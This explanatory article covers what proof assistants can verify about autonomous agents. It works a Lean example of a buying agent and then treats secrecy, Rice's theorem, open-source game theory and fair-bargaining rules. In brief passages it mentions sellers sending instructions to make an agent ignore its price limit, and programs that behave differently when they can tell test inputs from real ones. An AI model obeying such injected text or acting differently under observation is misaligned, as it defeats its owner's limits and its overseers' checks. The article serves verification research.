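# Proof Assistants for Verifying Autonomous Agents: What Can Be Proved, and What Practical Use Would Take

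## What a proof assistant checks, and what an autonomous agent is

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program inside it, the kernel, checks each finished proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known proof assistants. Mathematicians use them to check long arguments, and engineers use them to show that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program has to do.

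An autonomous agent is also a program, one that takes in observations and picks actions without a person approving each one. In principle, a proof assistant can check theorems about what an agent will do, for instance that a purchasing agent never offers more than its owner allows. How far anyone should rely on such a theorem depends on what the kernel has checked and how much of the agent the theorem describes.

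### How a proof gets checked

A user first writes definitions, which in Lean are mostly ordinary data types and functions that a computer can run, and then states a theorem about them. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) give a very small example, a function `enc` that encrypts a one-bit message with a one-bit key by returning true exactly when the two bits differ. The theorem is that `enc (enc m k) k = m` for all `m` and `k`, which means that encrypting twice with the same key gives back the original message. The proof splits the claim into its four cases and computes both sides of the equation in each.

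In Lean, a proof is a piece of data called a term, and the theorem is the type of that term, much as "whole number" is the type of 7. Lean's kernel checks a proof by confirming that the term has the claimed type. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as containing only the minimum machinery for building expressions of Lean's logic and checking them. Freer and Subramanian put the reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++.

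It makes no difference to the checker whether a person wrote the proof by hand, a search routine assembled it, or a language model produced it after many failed attempts. The lecture notes compare this to cryptography, where a small trusted checker checks the work of a prover that need not be trusted. A rejection is less informative than an acceptance because it shows only that this particular proof fails. The statement may still be true even if nobody has found a proof.

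The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the kernel, and since a kernel can have bugs, Lean ships with several independently written ones. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two checkers now come with proofs of their own correctness. The trusted base also includes the axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three as standard and harmless, and a command lists the axioms behind any given theorem. The same command shows whether the theorem depends on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. If the theorem concerns a program that will run, the base also includes the compiler and the hardware.

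That leaves the definitions and the theorem statement, and no kernel can check that these match what their author meant. Suppose someone writes prices as natural numbers and proves `price - 60 ≥ 0` to show that a seller with a cost of 60 never makes a loss. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the true answer would be negative, so the theorem holds even at a price of 10. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the seller would still lose 50. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk, and recommend that someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone starts on a proof.

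### Testing, model checking and automatic solvers

A test runs a program on some inputs, while a theorem that begins "for every input" covers all of them. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in 1,800 simulated price negotiations each. It counted the negotiations in which a model broke a hard rule by naming a price outside the permitted range, going past its own private limit or attempting an invalid action. The worst model broke a rule in 2.06% of its negotiations, or about 37, and seven models broke none.

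For those seven, ordinary statistics give 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below roughly 0.17%, provided that future negotiations resemble the simulated ones. That is decent evidence for many purposes, but a seller who wants to break a buying agent will look for messages that nobody tested, and those negotiations will not resemble the simulated ones. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out that a program observed only on a set of test inputs can behave differently on every other input without anyone noticing. Testing deters such behaviour only if the program cannot distinguish real inputs from test inputs.

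Model checking goes further than testing. A tool explores the states that a model of the system can reach and looks for a violation, with little human help. However, the number of states increases very rapidly as the system grows. Heiser (2020), in *Verification and seL4*, contrasts model checking with theorem proving, which can handle infinitely many states and show that a program meets a full specification, but requires a great deal of labour.

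Automatic solvers such as Z3 try to prove or disprove a logical formula without human guidance. Heiser notes that they had already proved some simple systems correct. Their users normally have to trust a large, complex solver, while users of a proof assistant trust a small kernel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* therefore ranks Z3 below Isabelle in the assurance it provides. The seL4 project uses both, with solvers handling the last step from C code to machine code.

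### seL4 and CompCert

The two landmark results for ordinary software are now old, and the effort they took reflects a time when people wrote such proofs by hand.

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware (no relation to the kernel of a proof assistant). In 2009 its developers completed an Isabelle proof that its C code behaves exactly as its specification prescribes. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, from the research group behind the work, gives the size: 7,500 lines of verified C, 200,000 lines of proof, and about 25 person-years for design, programming and verification together. The group found 144 bugs while verifying the C code, on top of 16 that testing and student projects had turned up earlier. The proofs have since grown to nearly a million lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*,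 as the group added security properties and more types of processor. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, recall that a drone running seL4 withstood six weeks of attack by an expert team, and also that few commercial projects could justify such costs.

The seL4 project reports no functional defect in the verified code in the more than 15 years since 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in its assumptions about hardware. The project still runs hundreds of tests on every change, including tests of the specification that check whether the kernel's interface does what the developers intended.

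CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Coq that the machine code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reported 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years of work. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* later put the figures at 100,000 lines and six person-years. In 2011, a team looking for compiler bugs tested CompCert's development version with randomly generated programs for six processor-years and found no wrongly compiled code.

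Leroy listed what users still had to trust: the formal descriptions of C and of the machine language, some unverified stages such as the parser and the linker, the tools that turned the Coq code into a runnable compiler, and Coq itself. He worried least about Coq. He thought the formal descriptions were the most delicate item, because someone has to judge whether they match the language programmers actually use. That judgement is harder for agents, because no standard defines how a bargaining partner behaves in the way that one defines C.

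### What an agent is

Formally, an agent is a function from its history, meaning everything it has observed so far, to its next action. If the agent makes random choices, the function returns a probability for each possible action. Zhang and colleagues use a definition of this kind. Their negotiator's input is the messages and prices exchanged so far, its private information (such as its own price limit) and its current beliefs about the other side. Its action is a decision (offer, accept or reject), a price if it makes an offer, and a message in plain language.

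A language-model agent has several parts:

- the trained model, whose numerical weights turn a text into probabilities for the next piece of text
- the rule for picking from those probabilities
- the instructions, or prompt
- the tools it may call, such as a search engine or a payment service
- the surrounding code, which assembles the history into a text, runs the model, extracts an action from the reply and carries it out.

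The negotiators in *TERMS-Bench* share their surrounding code and prompts, so differences in the results come from the models. An agent's parts together amount to a function from histories to actions, and in that sense a theorem about the agent is meaningful. The practical difficulty is that most of this function is in the weights, which nobody wrote as rules. Replacing the model with a newer version or editing the prompt also produces a different function, to which an old theorem may no longer apply.

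### A buyer with a limit of 100

Suppose a buying agent's owner values an item at 100 and will pay no more than that, while the seller's cost is 60. Neither side knows the other's number. At a price *p*, the owner gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 60, so the gains always add up to 40. Any price from 60 to 100 leaves neither side worse off than no deal. Negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement.

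The simplest such buyer follows a fixed rule. It opens at 50 and raises its offer by 5 after each message from the seller, but never goes above the seller's latest asking price or above 100. In Lean:

```lean
structure Message where
  text : String   -- what the seller wrote
  ask  : Nat      -- the price the seller asked

-- the newest message comes first
def offer : List Message → Nat
  | []        => 50
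  | m :: past => min 100 (min m.ask (offer past + 5))

theorem offer_at_most_100 (history : List Message) :
    offer history ≤ 100 := by
  cases history <;> simp only [offer] <;> omega
```

If the seller asks for 90, then 80, then 70, the buyer answers with 55, 60 and 65. If the seller then drops to 66, the buyer offers 66 and they have a deal, which gives the buyer's side 34 and the seller 6.

The theorem states that the offer is at most 100 for every message history, and the last line is its proof. The proof separates the empty history from all the others, replaces `offer` with its definition and leaves the remaining inequality to `omega`, a search routine for arithmetic. For a non-empty history, the inequality holds because the smaller of 100 and any other number is at most 100.

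This result takes one line of work, and it holds for a conversation of any length and for any text a seller could send, including threats, lies and instructions to ignore the limit. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many possible conversation histories.

It also leaves out a great deal. A buyer that always offers 0 satisfies the same theorem but would never buy anything from this seller. Leroy similarly observed that a compiler that refuses every program counts as verified but is useless. A buyer that offers 100 straight away also satisfies the theorem, and real agents fail in a similar way. In the experiments in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language-model buyers whose budget was at or above the retail price tended to overpay while staying within budget, because they accepted the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget instead of pushing for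 a better one.

The theorem's wording leaves other gaps. It covers only offers, so if the surrounding code has a separate command for accepting the seller's price, the agent could accept 150 and the theorem would still be true. It limits each offer but not the total, which matters once the agent buys ten items. It also doesn't specify whether 100 means dollars or cents, or show that the code that reads the seller's message fills in `ask` correctly. An owner who wants these guarantees has to add them to the specification or trust the code outside it.

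If a language model's reply replaces the rule in the last line of `offer`, the proof fails because Lean has no definition of that reply to reason from. If the reply replaces only the inner part and the outer `min 100` stays in place, essentially the same proof works for any number the model suggests. The proof then guarantees that the offer never exceeds 100, but it still doesn't show whether the agent bargains well.

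### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Agents that agree on a price still face the problem of keeping the agreement. The standard model of this problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
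| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player scores 1 more by defecting than by cooperating (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Yet moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both players' scores from 0 to 2. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. As Duclaux and colleagues set out, only the order of the scores matters: a player gets the most by defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone.

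The buyer and the seller can face a Prisoner's Dilemma right after they agree. Suppose they agree on a price of 80, and each must send the money or the goods without seeing whether the other has done so. If both deliver, each gains 20. If the buyer receives the goods without paying, the buyer gains 100 and the seller loses 60. If the seller keeps both the goods and the money, the seller gains 80 and the buyer loses 80. If neither delivers, both get 0. Both sides' payoffs have the order that defines the game, so in a single exchange, with no court and no reputation at stake, each does better by sending nothing.

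## Which kinds of behaviour can be stated as a theorem

The theorem that the buyer never offers more than 100 covers only one of the things the buyer's owner cares about. The owner also wants the negotiation to end and the seller not to find out the limit. These claims differ in logical form, and the form determines how to prove them and whether a test could refute them.

All of them are claims about runs. A run, or trace, is the complete record of one execution. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model it as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. For the buyer, a state can hold the seller's latest asking price and the buyer's latest offer. The example negotiation then goes (90, 55), (80, 60), (70, 65), (66, 66) and stays there. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the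 set.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property rules out some bad event. For example, "never offers above 100" means that offerᵢ ≤ 100 at every step *i* of every run. Any violation happens at an identifiable step and nothing later can undo it, so one finite transcript is enough to refute the claim. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves.

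A liveness property requires some good event to happen eventually. For example, "the negotiation ends in a deal" means that every run contains a step at which the offer equals the asking price. After 1,000 messages without a deal, the next message could still bring one, so no finite transcript, and therefore no test, can refute the claim.

The buyer doesn't have this property. If a seller asks for 120 forever, the buyer raises its offer to 100 and repeats it forever. The theorem needs an assumption about the seller, for instance that no asking price exceeds 100. The deal then comes by the tenth message, because the gap between the offer and 100 starts at 50 and shrinks by 5 with every message that brings no deal. Liveness proofs generally rely on a quantity like this gap, which keeps falling but can't fall forever.

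An owner who does not want to assume anything about sellers can make the buyer walk away after 20 messages. "Ends within 20 messages" is a safety property, because a twenty-first message would visibly violate it.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The buyer's owner needs both, because ruling out a buyer that always offers 0 requires a liveness property, such as "buys eventually if the asking price stays between 60 and 100".

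### Secrecy compares two runs

Now suppose the limit is a secret number *L* instead of the fixed 100. No single run can show whether it gives *L* away, because that depends on what the buyer would have done with a different limit. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term hyperproperty for a requirement on the whole set of runs a system can produce. Noninterference, the strict form of secrecy, requires that if the seller sends the same messages in two runs, the buyer sends the same replies, whatever the two limits are.

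One can often turn such a claim back into an ordinary safety property by running two copies of the program side by side, with different secrets and the same public inputs, and proving that their outputs never differ. Clarkson and Schneider showed that, with k copies, this works for every hyperproperty whose violations can always be shown by k finite runs.

The buyer fails the two-copy test. Against a seller who keeps asking for 120, buyers with limits of 95 and 100 make identical offers until the tenth message, when the first repeats 95 and the second offers 100. A seller can wait until an offer repeats and then ask for that amount. The buyer with a limit of 100 then pays 100, and the seller takes the whole gain of 40, even though the safety theorem still holds.

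Secrecy proofs also carry over less easily from a formal model to a real agent. The outer `min 100` lets us prove the price limit without analysing the language model, but Clarkson and Schneider give an example where this shortcut fails for secrecy. If a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit stays within those possibilities, yet it leaks the secret completely. So a proof that allows the language model to output anything can establish a price limit, but it can't establish that the actual model keeps a secret.

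### What a trading agent may reveal

No redesign will let the buyer keep its limit strictly secret, obey that limit, and still buy at a price above 0. Suppose an agent with a limit of 100 buys at 95. Noninterference requires that, after the same messages, it would also buy at 95 if its limit were 60, which would break the limit. If the limit can be any number from 0 up, the same argument rules out every price above 0.

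Many ordinary programs have the same problem. A failed login reveals that the guessed password was wrong, as Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, point out. Their solution is to list the expressions whose values the program may reveal, and to require identical behaviour only when two runs agree on those expressions. For a buyer deciding whether to accept a price *p*, the expression is "*p* ≤ *L*", and the theorem becomes:

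for all *p*, *L* and *L′*, if (*p* ≤ *L* ⇔ *p* ≤ *L′*), then accept(*L*, *p*) = accept(*L′*, *p*).

*A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017) contains a machine-checked proof of nearly this statement, written in the verification language F\* using the solver Z3. The program moves *k* units of money out of an account if the secret balance is greater than *k*. The recipient learns only whether the balance was large enough.

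One such answer leaks little, but a negotiation can contain many. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a loop that repeats a check of this kind with different amounts to learn a wallet's whole balance bit by bit. Their definition rejects a program that contains the loop, but in a negotiation the seller can do the repeating, so the agent's program need not contain it. A seller who may ask "would you pay *p*?" without committing to sell can find a limit between 0 and 127 in seven questions, even though the theorem above holds for each answer.

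The policy therefore has to cover the whole conversation. In *CoCon*, Popescu, Lammich and Hou (2020) proved such policies in Isabelle for a system that manages submissions to academic conferences. One of their theorems is that a group of users learns nothing about a paper beyond its last submitted version unless one of them becomes an author. The general form has a trigger (here, becoming an author) and a bound (the last version). For any run in which the trigger never occurs, and any alternative secret that the bound allows, there must be another run that contains the alternative secret and looks identical to the observers.

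A sensible bound for the buyer is that after a purchase at price *p*, the seller cannot rule out any limit from *p* upwards. The rule that raises its offer by 5 violates this. Against the patient seller, a buyer with a limit of 120 would have gone on to 105, so the repeated offer of 100 rules that limit out. A buyer could satisfy the bound by fixing a price of 80 without looking at its limit, offering 80 if the limit allows, and otherwise leaving. It would lose some trades by keeping its limit secret in this way. If its limit is 100 and the seller's cost is 90, both sides would gain from a price of 95, but this buyer never offers it.

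*Bounded-Deducibility Security* (Popescu, Lammich and Bauereiss, 2014) provides the general definition as an Isabelle library for arbitrary transition systems, which could include a bargaining agent. Popescu and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is weak because it counts every possible explanation of the observations as plausible, so a seller who knows from other sources that most such buyers have limits near 100 can still guess well. As usual, the proof also covers only part of the product. When two conferences used CoCon, a critical bug turned up in the unverified web code around the verified core.

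In *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, Jamroga and Tabatabaei propose judging a leak by whether it gives an adversary a strategy for doing damage. They compare a blogger who publishes her grandmother's maiden name with one who publishes her mother's, which her bank uses to identify callers. By that standard, a seller who learns from a one-off sale at 95 that the buyer's limit was at least 95 has learnt nothing useful. But if the two trade again, the seller can open at 95 and refuse to go lower.

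### Probabilities

Some requirements state that a run must have property *P* with probability at least *q*. Suppose a seller picks one asking price at random from the whole numbers 81 to 120 and never changes it. The buyer with a limit of 100 gets a deal at 20 of these 40 prices, so the probability of a deal is exactly one half. A proof assistant can check that calculation, but the distribution of sellers is a premise, so the theorem does not apply if real sellers behave differently.

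Secrecy can also be stated probabilistically. *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* proves it for the one-time pad, which is the earlier `enc` function with longer messages and a random key. Every ciphertext is equally likely, whichever message is encrypted. For any two messages, the proof pairs each key that encrypts one to a given ciphertext with the key that encrypts the other to the same ciphertext.

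An owner might settle for an upper bound on the average number of bits that leak. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) classifies such a bound as a liveness hyperproperty, which means that no finite set of finite runs can refute it, so testing can't replace a proof, as with ordinary liveness.

### What agents can guarantee against others

A strategic property holds if the agent has a strategy that guarantees an acceptable outcome whatever strategies the others use. Once the agent's program is fixed, the theorem only has to cover every strategy of the others. The theorem about offers already has this form. Other strategic properties relate both sides' actions. For example, an agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

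Coalition Logic is a formal language for claims about groups. Its central formula, [*G*]φ, means that group *G* can ensure φ regardless of what everyone else does. *Lean Formalization of Completeness Proof for Coalition Logic with Common Knowledge* (Obendrauf, Baanen and colleagues, 2024) defines a version in Lean that adds formulas for what an agent knows and for common knowledge (everyone in the group knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on).

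If one treats a whole negotiation as a single step, the logic can express the following claims about the buyer with a limit of 100 and the seller with a cost of 60:

- [buyer](no deal, or a price of at most 100) is true.
- [seller](no deal, or a price of at least 60) is true.
- [buyer](deal) is false, because the seller can refuse.
- [buyer, seller](deal) is true.

One axiom of the logic lets separate groups combine their guarantees. From the first two claims, it follows that the buyer and the seller together can ensure that any deal falls between 60 and 100. The logic can also describe the Prisoner's Dilemma that follows the deal, where the pair can ensure that both deliver but neither can ensure it alone. The knowledge formula expresses secrecy. The seller knows that the limit is at least 95 if this is true in every state the seller can't distinguish from the actual one.

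Obendrauf and colleagues proved in Lean that the logic's axioms are sound (everything provable from them is true in every model) and complete (everything true in every model is provable). The project is about 6,000 lines long, and almost 4,000 of those lines also serve simpler versions of the logic. These theorems are about the logic and don't verify any agent. To use them for that, someone would have to describe the buyer and the seller as a model in Lean and prove the formulas there. Even then, [buyer]φ would only mean that a suitable strategy exists, and a given buying agent might not follow it. The logic also can't express "eventually", payoffs or probabilities. Much of what an owner wants would therefore need a richer logic or a direct definition in Lean.

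### Rice's theorem

Several papers argue that nobody can verify the behaviour of advanced AI even in principle. They rely on Rice's theorem, from 1953, which has four premises:

- The programs in question are all the programs one can write in a general-purpose language, including those that never finish.
- The property concerns what a program does. "Never offers above 100" qualifies, and "has fewer than 100 lines" doesn't.
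- Some programs have the property and others lack it.
- The verifier is a single procedure that always finishes and gives the right answer, yes or no, for every program.

No such verifier exists. For the price limit, we can prove this by taking any program *M* and writing an agent that runs *M* and then offers 150 if *M* halts. This agent breaks the limit exactly when *M* halts. A verifier for the price limit could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

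*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) validly extends the theorem to interactive agents by treating an agent and its environment as one computation that outputs their history. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that "no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain". This doesn't follow, because Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, whereas an engineer needs a proof for one program and can write that program so that the proof is easy. The buyer's theorem, for example, covers an infinite input domain in one line. The paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that some safe systems have no proof of safety in a given formal framework, but an engineer who can't prove one design safe can choose another.

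In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and propose building the system from parts proven to have the desired property, combining them only in ways that preserve it. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they suggest a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one, much as `min 100` replaces any number above 100 with 100. They also warn that a language model that always finishes its reply can become part of an agent that never stops if someone puts it in a loop, so they propose capping the number of steps.

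The cap has to apply to the whole conversation. Suppose an agent checks, after *n* messages, whether *M* halts within *n* steps, and offers 150 if it does. Every reply comes in finite time, yet deciding whether the agent ever breaks the limit is as hard as the halting problem. If both the number and the length of messages are capped, there are finitely many conversations, and checking them all would settle the question, though in practice there are usually too many to check.

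In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) doubts that the theorem applies as widely as its users think. He argues that it can't in general settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable for an arbitrary machine. His objection doesn't affect the price limit, where the halting argument applies directly.

Rice's theorem does limit what an agent can verify when it can't choose which program it has to judge. Suppose a seller hands over its code, and the buyer wants to know whether that code will deliver the goods after payment. The seller can write a program that runs a copy of the buyer's check on its own code and keeps the goods if the check approves. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* describes an adversary of this kind. A check that always finishes and never wrongly approves must therefore reject some programs that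 would have delivered. The buyer then loses deals with honest sellers whose code it can't analyse. It can reduce that loss by asking sellers to send a proof with the code, since the seller then has to find the proof and the buyer only has to check it, which is mechanical. The same difficulty arises within a single agent if it writes and runs new code as it works, because the old proof doesn't cover the new program.

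## Properties that matter for cooperation and bargaining

After agreeing on a price of 80, the buyer and the seller face a Prisoner's Dilemma over delivery. This becomes an open-source game if each side leaves delivery to a program that can read the other program's source code before acting. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own.

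*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that players can sustain cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma by submitting programs that read each other's text. The paper's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and score 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated scores at most 0.

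Equilibrium alone is a weak guarantee, though. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least its threat point, the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the price negotiation, either side can refuse to trade, so both threat points are 0, and every price from 60 to 100 is the outcome of some program equilibrium. A proof of equilibrium therefore doesn't determine the price. It also concerns a pair of programs, but an owner controls only one, so the owner needs theorems about that program that hold whatever the other side submits.

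### Properties of a program that cooperates

X(Y) denotes the action that program X takes after reading program Y. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines X as unexploitable if there is no Y for which X(Y) is cooperation and Y(X) is defection. This is a safety property that has to hold against every opponent.

A program that always defects is unexploitable too, so the owner also wants the program to cooperate with a copy of itself (X(X) = cooperate). That claim concerns a single run, so one test is enough to check it if the program makes no random choices.

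Against an opponent that cooperates with everybody, X scores 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating, and Barasz and colleagues regard cooperating in this case as a serious flaw. The general requirement is that X defects against every Y that would cooperate even with a program that always defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) proves that one of its agents never defects against an opponent that cooperates. No program can have both properties. Which one an owner should want depends on whether the payoffs include everything at stake. If a seller's program ships goods to anyone who asks, for example, a buyer's program scores well by taking them without paying, but the game's payoffs don't account for the fact that this is fraud.

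| Program | Unexploitable | Cooperates with copies | Cooperates with rewritten copies | Wastes no cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | no | yes | yes | no |
| Always defects | yes | no | no | yes |
| Cooperates only with exact copies | yes | yes | no | yes |

Adding a blank line to one copy of the exact-copy program makes the two versions defect against each other, although their programmers had the same intention. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Two companies that write their agents separately would practically never produce the same text, and a company that updates its agent would lose all its existing partners.

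No program that always finishes can be unexploitable and also cooperate with every program that behaves exactly as it does, however that program is written. The proof extends the trick of the seller who runs the buyer's check on its own code. Given an unexploitable X that always finishes, let Y be a program that works out X(Y), X's move against Y. Y defects against everyone if that move is cooperation, and otherwise copies whatever X would do against each opponent. X cannot cooperate with Y, because Y would then defect and exploit it. So X defects against Y, even though Y behaves exactly like X against every opponent.

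A theorem about robustness to rewriting has to specify which partner programs it covers. These could be all programs that differ only in variable names, or all programs that come with a short enough proof that they will cooperate. The second option is the idea behind proof-based agents.

Another approach is to run the opponent's program instead of reading it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies such programs, which treat two opponents alike if they act alike. But two of these programs would simulate each other forever unless something breaks the loop. If a program breaks it by sometimes cooperating without running the simulation, a defector can exploit it on those occasions, so it is no longer strictly unexploitable.

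The remaining property is keeping a conditional commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes this as a function from the other players' commitments to one's own action. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the everyday example of legal contracts, in which each party promises to perform on condition that the other has made the same promise. The theorem to prove is that X(Y) is the promised action for every Y that meets the condition. The proof is easy when the condition is that two texts are equal. When the condition is about behaviour, each side's promise refers to the other's, and the proof must show that this circular reference leads to a definite action.

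### Properties of a bargaining agent

For the buyer with a limit of 100, the main bargaining properties come out as follows.

| Property | Statement for the buyer | Kind of theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Never worse than no deal | It never pays more than 100, and never pays without receiving the goods | Safety |
| No mutually better deal left unused | If the seller's cost is below 100, they trade | Liveness, about both agents |
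| Stays within the owner's mandate | It takes only actions that the owner has authorised | Safety |
| Gives no reward to threats | No seller expects more from threatening than from not threatening | Probabilistic, compares runs |
| Reports preferences truthfully | When asked for its limit, it states the true one | Safety |
| Ends in bounded time | It sends at most 20 messages | Safety |

"Never worse than no deal" covers more than the earlier theorem about offers, because it also requires the buyer's program to be unexploitable during delivery. Meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee that the program stays within its mandate. For example, a purchase at 95 from a supplier the owner has banned is numerically better than no deal but still outside the mandate.

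The buyer can't guarantee a deal alone, so a theorem about efficiency has to assume something about the seller or cover both programs. When price is the only term, any trade between 60 and 100 is efficient, and only a failure to trade is wasteful. When other terms are negotiable, a deal can be wasteful too. Suppose the two agree on 80 with delivery in a month, although delivery tomorrow would be worth 20 more to the buyer and cost the seller only 2 more. Both would prefer 85 with delivery tomorrow.

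A limit on messages is easy to prove, but it lets whoever makes the last offer turn that offer into an ultimatum. The other side then has to decide whether to accept a deal it considers unfair.

### A dispute over what is fair

Suppose the buyer thinks 80 is fair, because it splits the gain of 40 equally, and the seller demands 90 as a final price. At 90 the seller gains 30 and the buyer 10. A buyer that always accepts will face this demand, or a worse one, from every seller that can predict its behaviour. But a buyer that always refuses such demands will never trade with an honest seller whose idea of a fair price is slightly higher than its own.

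The buyer can instead accept 90 with probability *a*. The seller then expects to gain 30*a*. If *a* is below 2/3, this is less than the 20 it would gain by asking for 80.

The idea goes back to a 2013 post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, though the post does not include random acceptance. In its example, an agent considers payoffs of 12 each fair, while its opponent favors 11 for the agent and 13 for itself. Accepting the opponent's split would reward opponents for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. The agent can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent without creating that incentive, because the opponent gets less than the 12 it could have had. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

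The random version appears in Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a page on an online reference site, which credits it to Yudkowsky. There, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. The page suggests accepting an offer of *q* dollars, for *q* below 5, with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01. For the buyer, this becomes (20/(*p* − 60))^1.01 at any price *p* above 80:

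| Price demanded | Chance that the buyer accepts | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 85 | 79.8% | 19.96 | 12.0 |
| 90 | 66.4% | 19.92 | 6.6 |
| 95 | 56.8% | 19.89 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 49.7% | 19.86 | 0 |

The property to prove is that for every price *p* above 80,

*a*(*p*) × (*p* − 60) < 20.

With this formula for *a*(*p*), the left side equals 20 × (20/(*p* − 60))^0.01, which is below 20 because the fraction is below 1.

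Under this rule, a buyer facing a demand for 90 expects to gain 6.6, compared with 10 if it simply accepted, and about a third of these negotiations end without a trade. Together, the two sides expect to get about 26.6 of the 40 they could share. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give the other side no reason to lie about its preferences.

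The waste can be smaller than in the table, however. A commenter on the 2013 post suggested giving each side the share that the other side considers fair for it. Here the buyer would get 10 and the seller 20, for instance by trading at 86.67 with probability 3/4. Other commenters objected that the seller then gets 20 whatever it demands, so it gains nothing by demanding less.

People may already do something similar. Arbital reports experiments in which an average proposer could expect $4.74 from offering $4 and $4.80 from offering $5. Against people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, however, a proposer could expect $5.52 from offering $4 and only $4.95 from offering $5.

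The inequality is easy to prove, but it protects the buyer only if several premises hold:

- The demand is final. If the seller can come back with 80 after a refusal, and the buyer then accepts, the seller expects 30*a* + 20(1 − *a*) = 20 + 10*a*, so asking for 90 first pays whenever *a* is above 0. The buyer has to leave for good after refusing, or never accept 90 at all. Leaving for good also rules out deals with sellers who return for an honest reason, such as new information.
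- The seller has no alternative. If it can sell to someone else for 75 after a refusal, it gains 15 even then, and *a* has to be below 1/3.
- The seller's cost really is 60. If it is 70, the seller gains 10 at a price of 80 and 20 at 90, so *a* has to be below 1/2.
- The seller can't predict the random draw.

Commenters on Mikhail Samin's 2024 post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* raised the problem of repeated offers, and the original 2013 post had already warned about outside alternatives.

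The number 80 is also a premise, and no proof can justify it. If the owner writes 70 instead, essentially the same theorem can be proved, and the buyer will refuse more than half of all demands for an equal split. Yudkowsky's post assumes that some method for finding the fair point exists. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the rule by giving each player a set of outcomes it considers fair. In a proof assistant, someone would have to choose that set and supply it as an input to the theorem.

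### Threats and commitment races

Samin's post applies the same calculation to threats, using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In its example, a fair arrangement is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, and both get −100 if neither does. An agent facing a driver who has committed to going straight can swerve with probability 97%. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the fair arrangement. The two still crash in 3% of such encounters.

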